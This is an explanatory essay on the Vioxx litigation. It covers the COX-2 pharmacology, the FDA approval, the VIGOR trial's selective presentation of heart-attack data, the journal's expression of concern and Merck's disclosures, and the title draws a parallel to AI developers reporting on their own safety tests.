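# The Vioxx litigation and the selective reporting of safety tests, from Merck to AI developers

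## Vioxx, its approval and the legal duty to warn

Vioxx (rofecoxib) is a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold in the United States from May 1999 to September 2004, mostly to people with arthritis. Merck withdrew it after a long trial in which people on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than people on a placebo. In VIGOR, an earlier Merck trial of 8,076 arthritis patients, about five times as many people had heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck presented that result in 2000 as a benefit of naproxen.

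Tens of thousands of patients and a group of shareholders sued Merck over Vioxx, and the US government brought a criminal case. The courts had to decide when a company that tests its own product, and chooses how to word the results, has told people too little. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question, since they test their own models for dangerous behaviour and write the published reports on those tests.

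### Why Merck wanted to block only one enzyme

Ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin are painkillers known as non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs). They block cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation. Blocking COX also harms the digestive tract. People who take NSAIDs for long periods, as many arthritis patients do, can develop ulcers, bleeding and holes in the stomach wall.

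In the early 1990s scientists learned that the COX enzyme has two forms. COX-1 is active in most tissues all the time. It helps protect the stomach lining and helps platelets, which are cell fragments, clump together to start a clot. COX-2 appears mainly where there is inflammation. Older NSAIDs block both, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve pain with fewer stomach bleeds. *Selective inhibition of inducible cyclooxygenase 2 in vivo* (1994) supported this idea with animal experiments. A COX-2 blocker and the older drug indomethacin both stopped inflamed tissue from making prostaglandins, but only indomethacin also stopped the stomach from making them and caused lesions there.

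Merck first made rofecoxib in 1992. In *John McDarby v. Merck & Co., Inc*, a 2008 ruling on two Vioxx verdicts, the New Jersey Appellate Division described Merck as about to lose patent protection on six major drugs and racing Pfizer to market. The judges recounted the evidence that could support the jury's verdict and said they would not focus on Merck's defence, so their history of the drug is partial. Rofecoxib strongly favoured COX-2 over COX-1. *NSAIDs between past and present* (2024) puts its selectivity at 35-fold, compared with 7.6-fold for celecoxib (Celebrex), the competing drug that reached pharmacies first.

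### FitzGerald's hypothesis

COX enzymes also make two substances that act on the blood, so dividing the enzymes into one that protects and one that causes pain is too simple. Thromboxane, which platelets make with COX-1, narrows blood vessels and causes platelets to clump, while prostacyclin widens vessels and prevents clumping. Whether a clot forms depends partly on the balance between them.

Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied rofecoxib's effects on the kidneys in 36 healthy older adults, with partial funding from Merck. Volunteers took rofecoxib, indomethacin or a placebo for two weeks, and the researchers also measured the breakdown products of prostacyclin and thromboxane. Rofecoxib lowered the prostacyclin product in urine but did not affect thromboxane, while indomethacin lowered both.

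FitzGerald and his co-authors drew a hypothesis from this in a paper that reached the journal on 19 October 1998. If COX-2 makes much of the prostacyclin inside blood vessels, a drug that blocks only COX-2 would reduce prostacyclin, which restrains clotting. Platelets rely on COX-1, so they would go on making thromboxane, which promotes clotting. The result would be more clots, and so more heart attacks and strokes. Older NSAIDs cut prostacyclin by about as much, but they also reduce thromboxane. The concern was therefore about the balance between the two substances, and it applied to the whole class of selective COX-2 inhibitors. *Systemic Biosynthesis of Prostacyclin by Cyclooxygenase (COX)-2* (1999) reported the same pattern for celecoxib. Ibuprofen cut thromboxane in blood serum by 95% and celecoxib by about 7%, while both lowered the prostacyclin product in urine.

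Merck later emphasized a gap in the argument, which was that a urine test cannot show where in the body the prostacyclin came from. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) cited the company's own rabbit and dog studies, which suggested that arteries make prostacyclin with COX-1, in which case Vioxx would not affect that production. The question is still open, and *Widening the Prostacyclin Paradigm* (2023) calls the origin of the urinary traces controversial. The other half of the balance also has a weakness. According to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (2017), a drug must block more than 95% of COX-1 before platelets clump noticeably less, and only aspirin and, in some situations, high-dose naproxen block that much. On that view, most older NSAIDs give little protection against clots, and how strongly a drug blocks COX-2 matters more than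 whether it spares COX-1.

Even so, the hypothesis predicted a specific harm that a trial could look for, and in 1998 Merck's staff took it seriously enough to start looking. The unexpected prostacyclin result appears in the Vioxx project team's minutes as early as April of that year. In May, Merck's outside scientific advisers recommended systematically collecting data on heart attacks and strokes in all Vioxx trials. Merck then set up panels of independent specialists to review such events without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

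Merck gave three reasons for those panels in its 2005 document, and they did not all suggest the same effect on the heart. One was FitzGerald's clotting hypothesis. The others were evidence that some older NSAIDs might protect the heart by restraining platelets, and a suggestion that COX-2 blockers might also protect it, by keeping fatty deposits in the arteries from rupturing. So the idea that a comparison drug might be protective predated VIGOR's results, which counts somewhat in Merck's favour.

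### What the approval data could and could not show

Much of the later argument depends on two statistical terms. One is relative risk, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another. Suppose 12 of 1,000 people who take a new hay fever tablet get a rash, compared with 6 of 1,000 who take an old one. The relative risk is 12/1,000 divided by 6/1,000, which is 2, so rashes are twice as common on the new tablet.

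With so few rashes, though, chance could easily have produced the difference. A confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, gives the range of values that are statistically compatible with the data. The standard approximation takes the natural logarithm of the relative risk (0.69 here), adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back. Here the standard error is √(1/12 − 1/1,000 + 1/6 − 1/1,000), or about 0.50, so the interval runs from 0.75 to 5.3. The new tablet might cause five times as many rashes as the old one, or somewhat fewer. Because the interval includes 1, which means no difference, statisticians would call the result "not significant", but that is far from showing that the tablets are equally safe. With ten times as many people and ten times as many rashes, the relative risk would still be 2, but the interval would shrink to between 1.5 and 2.7.

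Merck applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines, for approval of Vioxx on 23 November 1998. Merck included FitzGerald's study in the application and conceded that there might "theoretically" be a clotting risk with long-term use. It also reported that its trials had shown no statistically significant difference in clotting events between Vioxx and either placebo or older NSAIDs.

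That statement rested on small numbers. Merck's 2005 document counts serious clotting events, including heart attacks and strokes, per patient-year, meaning one person followed for one year. On Vioxx, 14 people had an event in 516 patient-years, compared with 4 in 156 on placebo, for a relative risk of 1.06 (confidence interval 0.34 to 3.23). In the comparison with older NSAIDs, which were diclofenac, ibuprofen and nabumetone but not naproxen, 34 people had an event in 1,657 patient-years on Vioxx and 16 did in 706 on the other drugs. The relative risk was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.50 to 1.67).

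These data were consistent with similar rates in all the groups, as Merck said, but also with Vioxx tripling the risk relative to placebo. The 2,253 Vioxx patients in the placebo comparison had taken the drug for less than three months on average, which is a poor test of a tablet that people with arthritis may take for years. None of the trials was designed to measure heart safety, and few of the patients were at high risk of heart disease.

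Maria Villalba, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, counted all clotting events, however serious. She found numerically more on Vioxx than on placebo, with a trend towards more in the longer trials, even though Merck had excluded people with a recent heart attack, unstable angina or stroke. But the events were few, and doses and lengths of treatment varied. She wrote that "with the available data, it is impossible to answer with complete certainty" whether the drug raised the risk, and she asked for a larger database.

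The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain. It had given the drug a six-month priority review because of the possible benefit to the stomach, and had consulted an outside advisory committee that April. The label carried no heart warning. In its approval letter, the FDA noted that new safety information might require a new label. It also told Merck that it would consider an advertisement misleading if it claimed that COX-2 selectivity made the drug safer than clinical studies had shown.

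Even the benefit to the stomach was not fully established at this stage. Endoscopy had found fewer ulcers in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking ibuprofen, but many such ulcers heal without symptoms, and the FDA (1999) told the public that only larger studies could establish whether the drug prevented serious complications. Merck was already running the VIGOR trial to try to answer that question.

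FDA officials later defended the decision. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate in 2004 that the original safety data "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke". That is accurate, but such limited data could hardly have shown an increase unless it was very large. The Sun Journal reported that Villalba said at an FDA meeting in February 2005 that "we were not asleep at the wheel". Her review partly supports her, since it plainly recorded the uncertainty, but the FDA did not pass that uncertainty on to doctors in the label.

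### The duty to warn

Most injured patients who sued Merck alleged failure to warn, the claim that a manufacturer did not tell users or their doctors about a danger it knew or should have known about. Each American state has its own version of the claim, but a claimant generally has to prove four things.

1. The maker knew of the danger, or should have known of it from the science available at the time.
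2. It gave no warning, or an inadequate one.
3. An adequate warning would have made a difference, typically because the doctor would not have prescribed the drug.
4. The drug caused the injury. This means both that it can cause such an injury at all (general causation) and that it caused this person's (specific causation).

The manufacturer of a prescription drug normally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, under what lawyers call the learned intermediary rule. A patient cannot get the drug without a prescriber, who has the training to weigh its risks against that patient's needs. In the Vioxx cases, the rule put the focus on what Merck had told physicians through the label, sales representatives and journal articles. It also gave Merck a defence if a doctor already knew of the risk or would have prescribed the drug anyway.

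The rule has exceptions. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court held in *Perez v. Wyeth* that a company that advertises a prescription drug directly to consumers may have to warn them too. Merck advertised Vioxx in magazines and on television, with the figure skater Dorothy Hamill. Merck could point out that the FDA had approved its label, but that defense was stronger in some states than in others.

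The first element, that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the risk, explains why the litigation is mainly about events after Vioxx was approved in May 1999. At approval, Merck had a plausible hypothesis and inconclusive data about cardiovascular risk, and it had given both to the FDA. A jury would have found it hard to say that Merck "should have known" much more than Villalba, the FDA's medical reviewer, did. The VIGOR trial later gave Merck new evidence of the risk.

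### Thousands of suits before one judge

By February 2005, less than five months after the withdrawal, 148 Vioxx suits were pending in 41 federal districts, and nearly 300 more were expected. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, in *In re Vioxx Products Liability* (2005), sent them all to Judge Eldon Fallon in New Orleans. The U.S. Code's *Multidistrict litigation* section lets the panel, a group of federal judges, move suits that share a question of fact to a single court. The shared questions were whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, and whether Merck knew and failed to say so. JURIST's *Vioxx pretrial proceedings assigned to Louisiana federal court* (2005) quotes Merck as saying it had "acted responsibly every step of the way".

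The panel gathered the suits in one court mainly to avoid repeating the same work hundreds of times. Each claimant's lawyers wanted the same internal emails and the same testimony from the same Merck scientists, and dozens of judges might have made conflicting rulings about them. Merck and most of the claimants favoured a single court and disagreed mainly about where it should be. A few claimants objected that the individual questions in their cases outweighed the common ones. They had a point, since knowing what caused one smoker's heart attack does little to explain another patient's stroke. The panel replied that Fallon could run separate tracks and return cases to their original courts early.

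This arrangement differs from a class action, in which one suit decides the claims of everyone in the group. Each Vioxx claimant kept a separate case under the law of a particular state, and Fallon's authority covered only the stages before trial. Afterwards, any case that had not ended was supposed to go back to the court it came from, though few cases in such proceedings do. The Federal Judicial Center's *Ten Steps to Better Case Management*, a guide for judges in Fallon's position, advises them to encourage early mediation and to settle or try all claims where possible. One common method is the bellwether trial, a trial of one case among thousands that helps both sides estimate what the rest may be worth.

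The federal panel cannot consolidate cases in state courts, and some states consolidated their own. In August 2005, at Merck's request, the Texas Multidistrict Litigation Panel ordered the Texas suits brought before one judge (*In re Vioxx Litigation*). New Jersey, Merck's home state, had its cases heard in Atlantic County. The shareholder suits went into a separate federal docket. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022) puts the eventual number of Vioxx lawsuits at more than 27,000. Judges and juries in several court systems therefore applied different states' laws to much the same evidence about Merck, and they did not always reach the same answer.

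### Timeline, 1998 to 2016

- **October–November 1998:** FitzGerald's group submits its paper on prostacyclin, and Merck applies to the FDA for approval of Vioxx.
- **20 May 1999:** The FDA approves Vioxx without a heart warning.
- **March 2000:** Merck receives the VIGOR results, reports them to the FDA and issues a press release.
- **November 2000:** The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes VIGOR.
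- **April 2002:** The FDA approves a new label that includes VIGOR's heart data.
- **30 September 2004:** Merck withdraws Vioxx worldwide.
- **16 February 2005:** The federal panel sends the injury suits to Judge Fallon.
- **November 2007:** Merck agrees to a $4.85 billion settlement of injury claims, without admitting fault.
- **November 2011:** Merck agrees to pay $950 million and to plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.
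- **January 2016:** Merck agrees to pay $830 million to settle the shareholder suit.

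## The VIGOR trial and how its heart attack result was published

Merck ran the VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) trial to find out whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, an older NSAID. It hoped to use the result to remove the standard stomach warning from the Vioxx label. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of its thirteen authors, Alise Reicin and Deborah Shapiro, worked for Merck. FDA reviewers accepted the stomach result, and the long dispute about the paper concerns its brief passage on heart attacks.

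### A trial designed around the stomach

Between January and July 1999, doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled the trial's 8,076 patients, all with rheumatoid arthritis. Half of them, chosen at random, took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, and the other half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The median follow-up was nine months.

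The trial used twice the highest Vioxx dose that the FDA had approved for long-term use. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, the FDA had asked for that dose. A high dose tests stomach safety more rigorously, but it doesn't show whether patients on ordinary doses would face the same risks. The trial had no placebo group because people with rheumatoid arthritis need pain relief. It could therefore show that patients on one drug had more heart attacks than patients on the other, but not whether Vioxx was causing them or naproxen was preventing them.

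Merck also excluded people who took aspirin, which would have made the stomach results harder to compare. It excluded anyone who had had a heart attack or bypass operation in the previous year, or a stroke in the previous two years. The remaining patients had a fairly low risk of a heart attack, and none were supposed to be taking aspirin, which many people use to prevent one.

The researchers planned to judge the trial on its primary endpoint, which was a confirmed ulcer with symptoms, or bleeding, a perforation or an obstruction in the upper digestive tract. Li wrote in the FDA's review of the trial's statistics, *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, that Merck planned to stop once at least 120 patients had had such an event and at least 40 of the events were complicated, such as a severe bleed. Independent panels also reviewed heart attacks and strokes, but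 only for a future pooled analysis. Bombardier and colleagues noted that the study design did not specify a separate analysis of heart events in VIGOR.

Confirmed stomach events occurred in 56 people on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen, or 2.1 and 4.5 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 0.5 (confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). At those rates, treating 41 people for a year with Vioxx instead of naproxen would prevent one stomach event. The reduction in complicated events was similar, with 16 on Vioxx and 37 on naproxen. The two drugs relieved arthritis equally well.

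More people had a serious adverse event of any kind on Vioxx than on naproxen, but Bombardier and colleagues did not give this count in their passage on general safety. Li found 378 such people on Vioxx and 315 on naproxen, a relative risk of 1.21 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.40). By the trial doctors' classification, 111 people on Vioxx and 50 on naproxen had serious cardiovascular events.

### One-fifth as many, or five times as many

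Bombardier and colleagues reported the heart attack result in both the abstract and the text. They wrote that heart attacks were "less common in the naproxen group", at 0.1% compared with 0.4% in the rofecoxib group, with a relative risk of 0.2 (confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7). This is accurate. A relative risk can be calculated with either drug's rate as the numerator, and both versions carry the same information.

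For every stomach outcome, however, the ratio was the Vioxx rate divided by the naproxen rate, so a figure below 1 meant Vioxx was the safer drug. In the heart attack ratio, a figure below 1 meant Vioxx was the more dangerous one. The main results gave 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 for the stomach and then 0.2 for heart attacks, and readers had to notice that the last ratio was reversed. The paper also described "a reduction" in heart attacks in the naproxen group. This wording treated the Vioxx rate as normal, although the trial had no placebo group to show what the normal rate was.

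The published paper gave no counts of heart attacks. Three of the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), later gave them in *Expression of Concern*. By 10 February 2000, the cut-off date for heart events, 17 people on Vioxx had had a heart attack in 2,315 person-years, compared with 4 on naproxen in 2,316. The heart attack rate on Vioxx was therefore 4.25 times the rate on naproxen. Dividing the naproxen rate by the Vioxx rate instead gives 0.24, which rounds to the published paper's 0.2.

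Merck received reports of three more heart attacks after that date, all in people on Vioxx. Counting those cases and the extra weeks of observation, there were 20 heart attacks in 2,698 person-years on Vioxx and 4 in 2,699 on naproxen, a relative risk of 5.00.

| Patients | Heart attacks, Vioxx | Heart attacks, naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, to 10 February 2000 | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
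| All, with the three later cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| No medical reason to take aspirin, to 10 February | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| No medical reason to take aspirin, with the later cases | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

Including the three missing cases would have left the paper's headline ratio at 0.2 (4/20) and raised the Vioxx percentage from 0.4% to 0.5%. For the overall result, putting naproxen rather than Vioxx in the numerator probably softened the message more than omitting the cases did.

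For stomach events, the paper included tables with the number of patients affected and a graph of how events built up over the months. For heart attacks, it gave percentages rounded to one decimal place, 0.4% of the 4,047 people on Vioxx and 0.1% of the 4,029 on naproxen. From these, readers could work out only that 15 to 18 people on Vioxx and 3 to 6 on naproxen had had a heart attack. Merck had given the FDA a chart in which the two groups began to separate after four to six weeks. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who testified for the patients in the New Jersey case, criticized the paper for leaving it out.

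Doctors could have weighed the harm against the benefit if they had been given the counts. In the full data, the Vioxx group had 16 more heart attacks than the naproxen group and 21 fewer complicated stomach events. For every 169 people treated for a year, there was one extra heart attack, and for every 128, one complicated stomach event was prevented. Vioxx might suit someone with a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart, but its balance of benefit and harm was much less favourable than the abstract suggested. The paper did report that deaths from cardiovascular causes were equally common in both groups, at 0.2%, as were strokes caused by blocked vessels.

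### The naproxen hypothesis

Bombardier and colleagues explained the difference in heart attack rates by suggesting that naproxen protects the heart. Low-dose aspirin prevents heart attacks by blocking COX-1 in platelets, and naproxen blocks COX-1 too. If naproxen works like aspirin, it prevented some heart attacks in the people who took it, and Vioxx caused none. Bombardier and colleagues wrote that the finding needed confirmation in larger studies.

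Merck presented evidence for this in January 2001, in an earlier *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* written for a meeting of the FDA's outside advisers. In its laboratory studies, naproxen still suppressed 93% of platelet clumping just before the next dose was due, when its effect should have been weakest, compared with 92% for low-dose aspirin. Ibuprofen had that strong an effect for only a few hours after each dose, and diclofenac never suppressed much more than a third of clumping. In VIGOR, people on naproxen had more nosebleeds and bruises, as one would expect if their blood clotted less easily.

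No one had tested whether naproxen itself prevented heart attacks, so Merck cited a six-month trial of flurbiprofen, another older NSAID, in patients with coronary disease. Flurbiprofen had cut repeat heart attacks by 70% compared with placebo. Merck also pointed out that its other Vioxx trials, which mostly compared the drug with a placebo or with NSAIDs other than naproxen, had found no significant excess of clotting events. The naproxen hypothesis would explain why VIGOR had found one.

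The main difficulty with Merck's explanation was how large naproxen's effect had to be. If Vioxx did nothing to the heart, naproxen must have prevented 16 of an expected 20 heart attacks, or 80%. Topol testified that aspirin prevents about 25%. Villalba, the FDA's medical reviewer, pointed out in March 2001 that naproxen would also have to have cut serious clotting events in general by 58%, more than the published studies showed for any antiplatelet drug.

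Because VIGOR recorded few heart attacks, the naproxen hypothesis is more plausible than the 80% figure suggests. The lower end of the confidence interval for the full data is 1.68. If that were the true ratio and Vioxx were harmless, naproxen would need to prevent only 40% of heart attacks (1 − 1/1.68). For the data up to 10 February, the lower end is 1.39, and naproxen would need to prevent only 28%, close to Topol's figure for aspirin. Adding the three omitted cases hardly changed the estimated ratio, but it made the naproxen hypothesis harder to believe. Even on the full data, a moderate protective effect from naproxen combined with bad luck could have produced the result, though that was not the most likely explanation.

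There was also little direct evidence that naproxen protected the heart. Shari Targum, an FDA medical officer who reviewed the heart data in December 2000, noted that no prospective trial had compared naproxen with a placebo for this purpose. She added that the results favoured naproxen whatever the cause, which matters to a doctor choosing between the two drugs. In August 2001 FitzGerald wrote that population studies offered no convincing evidence that naproxen or other NSAIDs protected the heart. Naproxen had been on sale for about twenty years by then, and Topol argued that someone should have noticed such a large benefit.

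Harlan Krumholz, another expert for the patients, drew on ADVANTAGE, a twelve-week Merck trial that also compared Vioxx with naproxen but allowed low-dose aspirin. Heart attacks and sudden deaths were still more common on Vioxx. He reasoned that aspirin should have made up for any protection the Vioxx patients lacked by not taking naproxen. The argument is weaker than it first appears, because many patients may not have taken aspirin even though the trial allowed it.

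On the day the stomach part of VIGOR ended, Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an email that the heart events were "clearly there" and were "mechanism based as we worried it was". In January 2001 he told colleagues that no one could prove naproxen's benefit explained all of the difference in heart events. A few days later, after seeing more data from other trials, he wrote that he was no longer worried. His emails suggest that he came to believe Vioxx was safe but knew the naproxen hypothesis was unproven.

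Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack or naproxen lowered it, as El-Malah and colleagues point out. Naproxen cannot explain the placebo-controlled result that ended the sale of Vioxx in 2004, which NEJM Clinician describes as an excess risk in people who took the drug for more than 18 months. But naproxen may still have contributed to the difference in VIGOR, since Vioxx could have raised the risk while naproxen lowered it.

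### Patients who should have been on aspirin

The paper included a second reassuring finding. About 4% of the patients were not taking low-dose aspirin even though they had a condition, such as a past heart attack or angina, for which the FDA's criteria called for it. Bombardier and colleagues reported that this group had 38% of the heart attacks, and that among the other patients the difference in heart attack rates between the drugs was not significant. A doctor could easily have concluded that Vioxx was safe for patients who did not need aspirin, and that aspirin would protect those who did.

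The 38% is 8 of the 21 heart attacks, all in people on Vioxx. Among the patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, 9 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen had heart attacks. The three omitted cases were all in this group. Adding them brings the count to 12 against 4 and raises the relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00, but the confidence interval (0.91 to 12.78) still includes 1.

Curfman and colleagues wrote that the omission had produced a "misleading conclusion" that the two groups of patients faced different risks. The conclusion was misleading, but mainly for other reasons. Even with the three cases restored, the VIGOR authors could still have written "not significant". Whether the count is 13 or 16, there are too few heart attacks to show that a drug is safe, and a confidence interval that reaches 10 or 12 is consistent with a very large increase in risk. A significant result in one group and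 a non-significant result in another also do not show that the groups differ.

Li analyzed all serious clotting events, which provided more data than heart attacks alone, using figures that included the later cases. Across all patients, such events were 2.37 times as likely on Vioxx as on naproxen. Among patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, they were 1.89 times as likely, with a confidence interval (1.03 to 3.45) that narrowly excludes 1. Targum also rejected the idea that the problem was confined to patients who should have been on aspirin.

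### Who set the cut-off date, and when

In a statement quoted in CMAJ (2006), the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, Merck defended the omission by saying that the three heart attacks came after a "pre-specified cut-off date". Thomas Schnitzer, one of the authors from outside Merck, defended the principle in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that researchers decide when a trial will stop before they begin to analyse it, and do not change the rules later. The principle is sound, because a company that could choose its stopping point after seeing the results could stop whenever the results looked best.

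The New Jersey Appellate Division described how this date was set. In November and December 1999, the trial's independent safety board, which could see which drug each patient was taking, discussed an excess of deaths and cardiovascular events on Vioxx. It let the trial continue but recommended a plan for analysing VIGOR's serious cardiovascular events separately. Reicin responded with a plan to stop counting these events on 10 February 2000. The count of stomach events continued until 9 March, four weeks longer.

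Other accounts differ on who chose the date. *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* attributes it to the trial's steering committee, two of whose 14 members were Merck employees. It also describes 10 February as the termination date for the whole study, which is hard to reconcile with a count of stomach events that ran into March. Schnitzer said that the safety board had chosen the date, and he put the gap between the two cut-offs at "two weeks or so", half its real length. These versions might be compatible if, for example, Reicin passed on a date that the committee had already picked. The court's timing fits the published paper, however. If the original design did not include a separate analysis of heart events, it cannot have included a cut-off date for one.

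The date was therefore "prespecified" only in a limited sense. Merck fixed it before the reports of the three heart attacks arrived, so it cannot have chosen the date to exclude those cases. But readers usually take "prespecified" to mean that no one had looked at the results yet, and Merck fixed the date about a year into the trial, after a board with access to the results had noticed more heart trouble on Vioxx.

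The earlier cut-off date also had a smaller statistical effect than the dispute might suggest. The later count added 3 heart attacks and 383 person-years on Vioxx, a rate of 0.78 per 100 person-years, only slightly above the 0.73 before the cut-off. The ratio between the two drugs' rates rose because no one on naproxen had a heart attack in the added time, when fewer than one would have been expected. Schnitzer had a point when he said that four times the risk and five times the risk are "essentially the same risk".

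Still, the paper could have given the result up to the main analysis's cut-off date of 10 February and added a sentence about the later cases. Merck did almost exactly that for the FDA, telling the agency about 11 patients whose possible clotting events had come in after the cut-off. The independent panels confirmed five of them: three heart attacks and a clot in a vein on Vioxx, and a stroke on naproxen. Merck said that including these patients "did not meaningfully alter the findings or conclusions".

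Sources disagree about when Merck sent that update. A timeline in CMAJ dates it to 2 August 2000. The New Jersey court, which describes the update's contents, dates it to 13 October 2000, as does Merck's own document for the advisers, written only a few months later. Merck had no reason to make its disclosure look later than it was, so 13 October is the better date. The FDA therefore had the three cases almost six weeks before the paper was published without them.

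### The expression of concern and the replies

The journal's editors learned of the extra heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA made the updated data public. Curfman and colleagues said they had assumed that the authors heard about the heart attacks too late to include them. They changed their minds because of a Merck memorandum dated 5 July 2000, which lawyers in the Vioxx litigation obtained by subpoena and which emerged in November 2005. It indicated that at least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks at least two weeks before they submitted the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication.

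The editors also thought the paper should have included other heart data from the memorandum. A computer diskette showed that someone had deleted some of those data from the manuscript two days before its submission on 18 May 2000. In HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Curfman said that a Merck editor had removed figures that included the number of heart attacks and deaths. Schnitzer said the deleted item was an empty table, so no data had been lost. The Last Psychiatrist (2006), a blog, also described the table, headed "CV events", as blank. An empty table would not explain Curfman's reference to deleted figures, and the public accounts do not resolve the difference. Either way, the deletion shows that someone had considered giving heart events their own table, as stomach events had, and then decided against it.

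On 8 December 2005 the journal published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem with a paper without retracting it. The editors asked the authors for a correction. Merck replied that the extra heart attacks did not materially change the paper's conclusions.

In two letters to the journal, the authors refused to correct the paper (summarized in Lamb, 2006, *Vioxx*). In one, Claire Bombardier and ten colleagues from outside Merck wrote that the article had "followed appropriate clinical trial principles" and denied deliberately leaving out the three heart attacks. In the other, Reicin and Shapiro defended the analysis and stressed that Merck had promptly told the FDA about the extra cases. The editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2006), stood by their notice in *Expression of concern reaffirmed*.

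Schnitzer's interview weakens the authors' case in one respect, because he said that the authors from outside Merck did not learn of the extra heart attacks until six months after publication. If so, eleven of the paper's thirteen authors did not have all the safety results when it was published, although colleagues at Merck did. Schnitzer argued that they did not need to know, because the later events were not part of the predefined study. That may fairly describe the statistical plan, but the outside authors were also vouching for the paper's account of the drug's risks, and they could not judge whether to mention results they had not seen.

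In their answer to Pharmaceutical Executive, the editors made a broader criticism that did not depend on the three heart attacks. They wrote that a report of a safety study must present all relevant data on risk, including unexpected adverse events. They thought VIGOR's paper should have given roughly equal space to the stomach and the heart, with at least one table and a graph for the heart data.

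### The journal's share of the blame

In 2005 the editors complained that the paper had presented the result as a lower risk on naproxen instead of a higher risk on Vioxx, but they had published it in that form themselves. An editor or reviewer could have objected to the reversed ratio, the missing counts and the untested explanation, which were all visible in the manuscript.

Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, makes this case at length and calls the journal's review lax. He is convincing about the framing but overstates other points. He describes the heart attack sentence as buried in the text, although the result is also in the abstract. He also suggests that tougher editors or FDA advisers could have prevented Vioxx's approval, but the FDA had approved it a year and a half before the paper appeared.

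Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's editor-in-chief, replied to similar criticism in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, which Health Business Group's *There he goes again* (2006) reproduced in part. He wrote that editors can publish only the data that authors submit and "have no subpoena powers". That is a fair answer about the three heart attacks and the July memorandum, but not about the framing, which editors could have noticed without such powers.

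It also does not explain why the journal waited so long. In February 2001, the FDA posted a review showing 20 heart attacks on Vioxx. James Wright, who had publicized the figure in a drug bulletin in January 2002, told CMAJ that the journal should have reacted when the FDA released it. Wright was a paid expert for five law firms in the Vioxx litigation, but the dates do not depend on his account. PharmaTimes' *NEJM credibilty knocked over Vioxx* (2006) reported that Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, made the same criticism of the delay. Even if the editors believed in 2001 that the authors had learned of the cases too late, they could have told readers then that the published count was out of date. They did so almost five years later, more than a year after Vioxx left the market.

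## What Merck told doctors and the FDA, 2000 to 2002

Besides the journal article, doctors heard about VIGOR through Merck's press releases, letters and more than 3,000 sales representatives. The FDA received the trial's data directly. Lawsuits and a congressional inquiry later made many of Merck's emails and sales instructions public, so readers can compare what its managers wrote to each other with what they told people outside the company.

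Both main sources lean against Merck. The New Jersey Appellate Division quoted the emails in a ruling that presented the facts in the light favourable to the jury's verdict. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) described the sales instructions. Waxman, a Democratic congressman, wrote it to brief his party's members of a House committee and drew on more than 20,000 pages of Merck documents. He acknowledged that he had no such files from other drug companies and could not say whether Merck behaved worse.

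### Two explanations for the FDA and one for the public

Merck's staff had discussed heart attacks and trial design years before VIGOR. California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks* describes a 1996 memo about letting patients in a stomach trial take aspirin, which would have made it harder to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. Alise Reicin, who later co-wrote the VIGOR paper, proposed excluding people at high risk of heart trouble so that a difference between the drugs "would not be evident". She evidently expected a difference, but this may have been because older NSAIDs reduce clotting, not because she thought Vioxx was harmful.

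Scolnick's first interpretation of VIGOR was more worrying, because he called the heart events "mechanism based". On 12 April 2000 he told Reicin that he was "in minor agony". He wanted a trial comparing 10,000 people on Vioxx with 10,000 on Tylenol (paracetamol), with low-dose aspirin for those who needed it and safety as the main outcome. He wrote in capitals that until Merck ran that trial, "we will not know for sure what is going on".

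Merck reported the results to the FDA and the public on 27 March, between those two emails. It offered the FDA two explanations: the naproxen hypothesis, and the imbalance FitzGerald had described, which could "theoretically" make clots slightly more likely on Vioxx. In its press release that day, Merck gave only the naproxen explanation. According to the New Jersey judges, Merck's scientists had already looked for studies showing that naproxen protected the heart so strongly and had found none.

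Merck disclosed the difference in heart events less than three weeks after the trial ended. In a press release, it reported "significantly fewer thromboembolic events" on naproxen and said it was telling researchers in its other trials to allow aspirin where appropriate. But it did not say in the release that it had named Vioxx itself as a possible cause.

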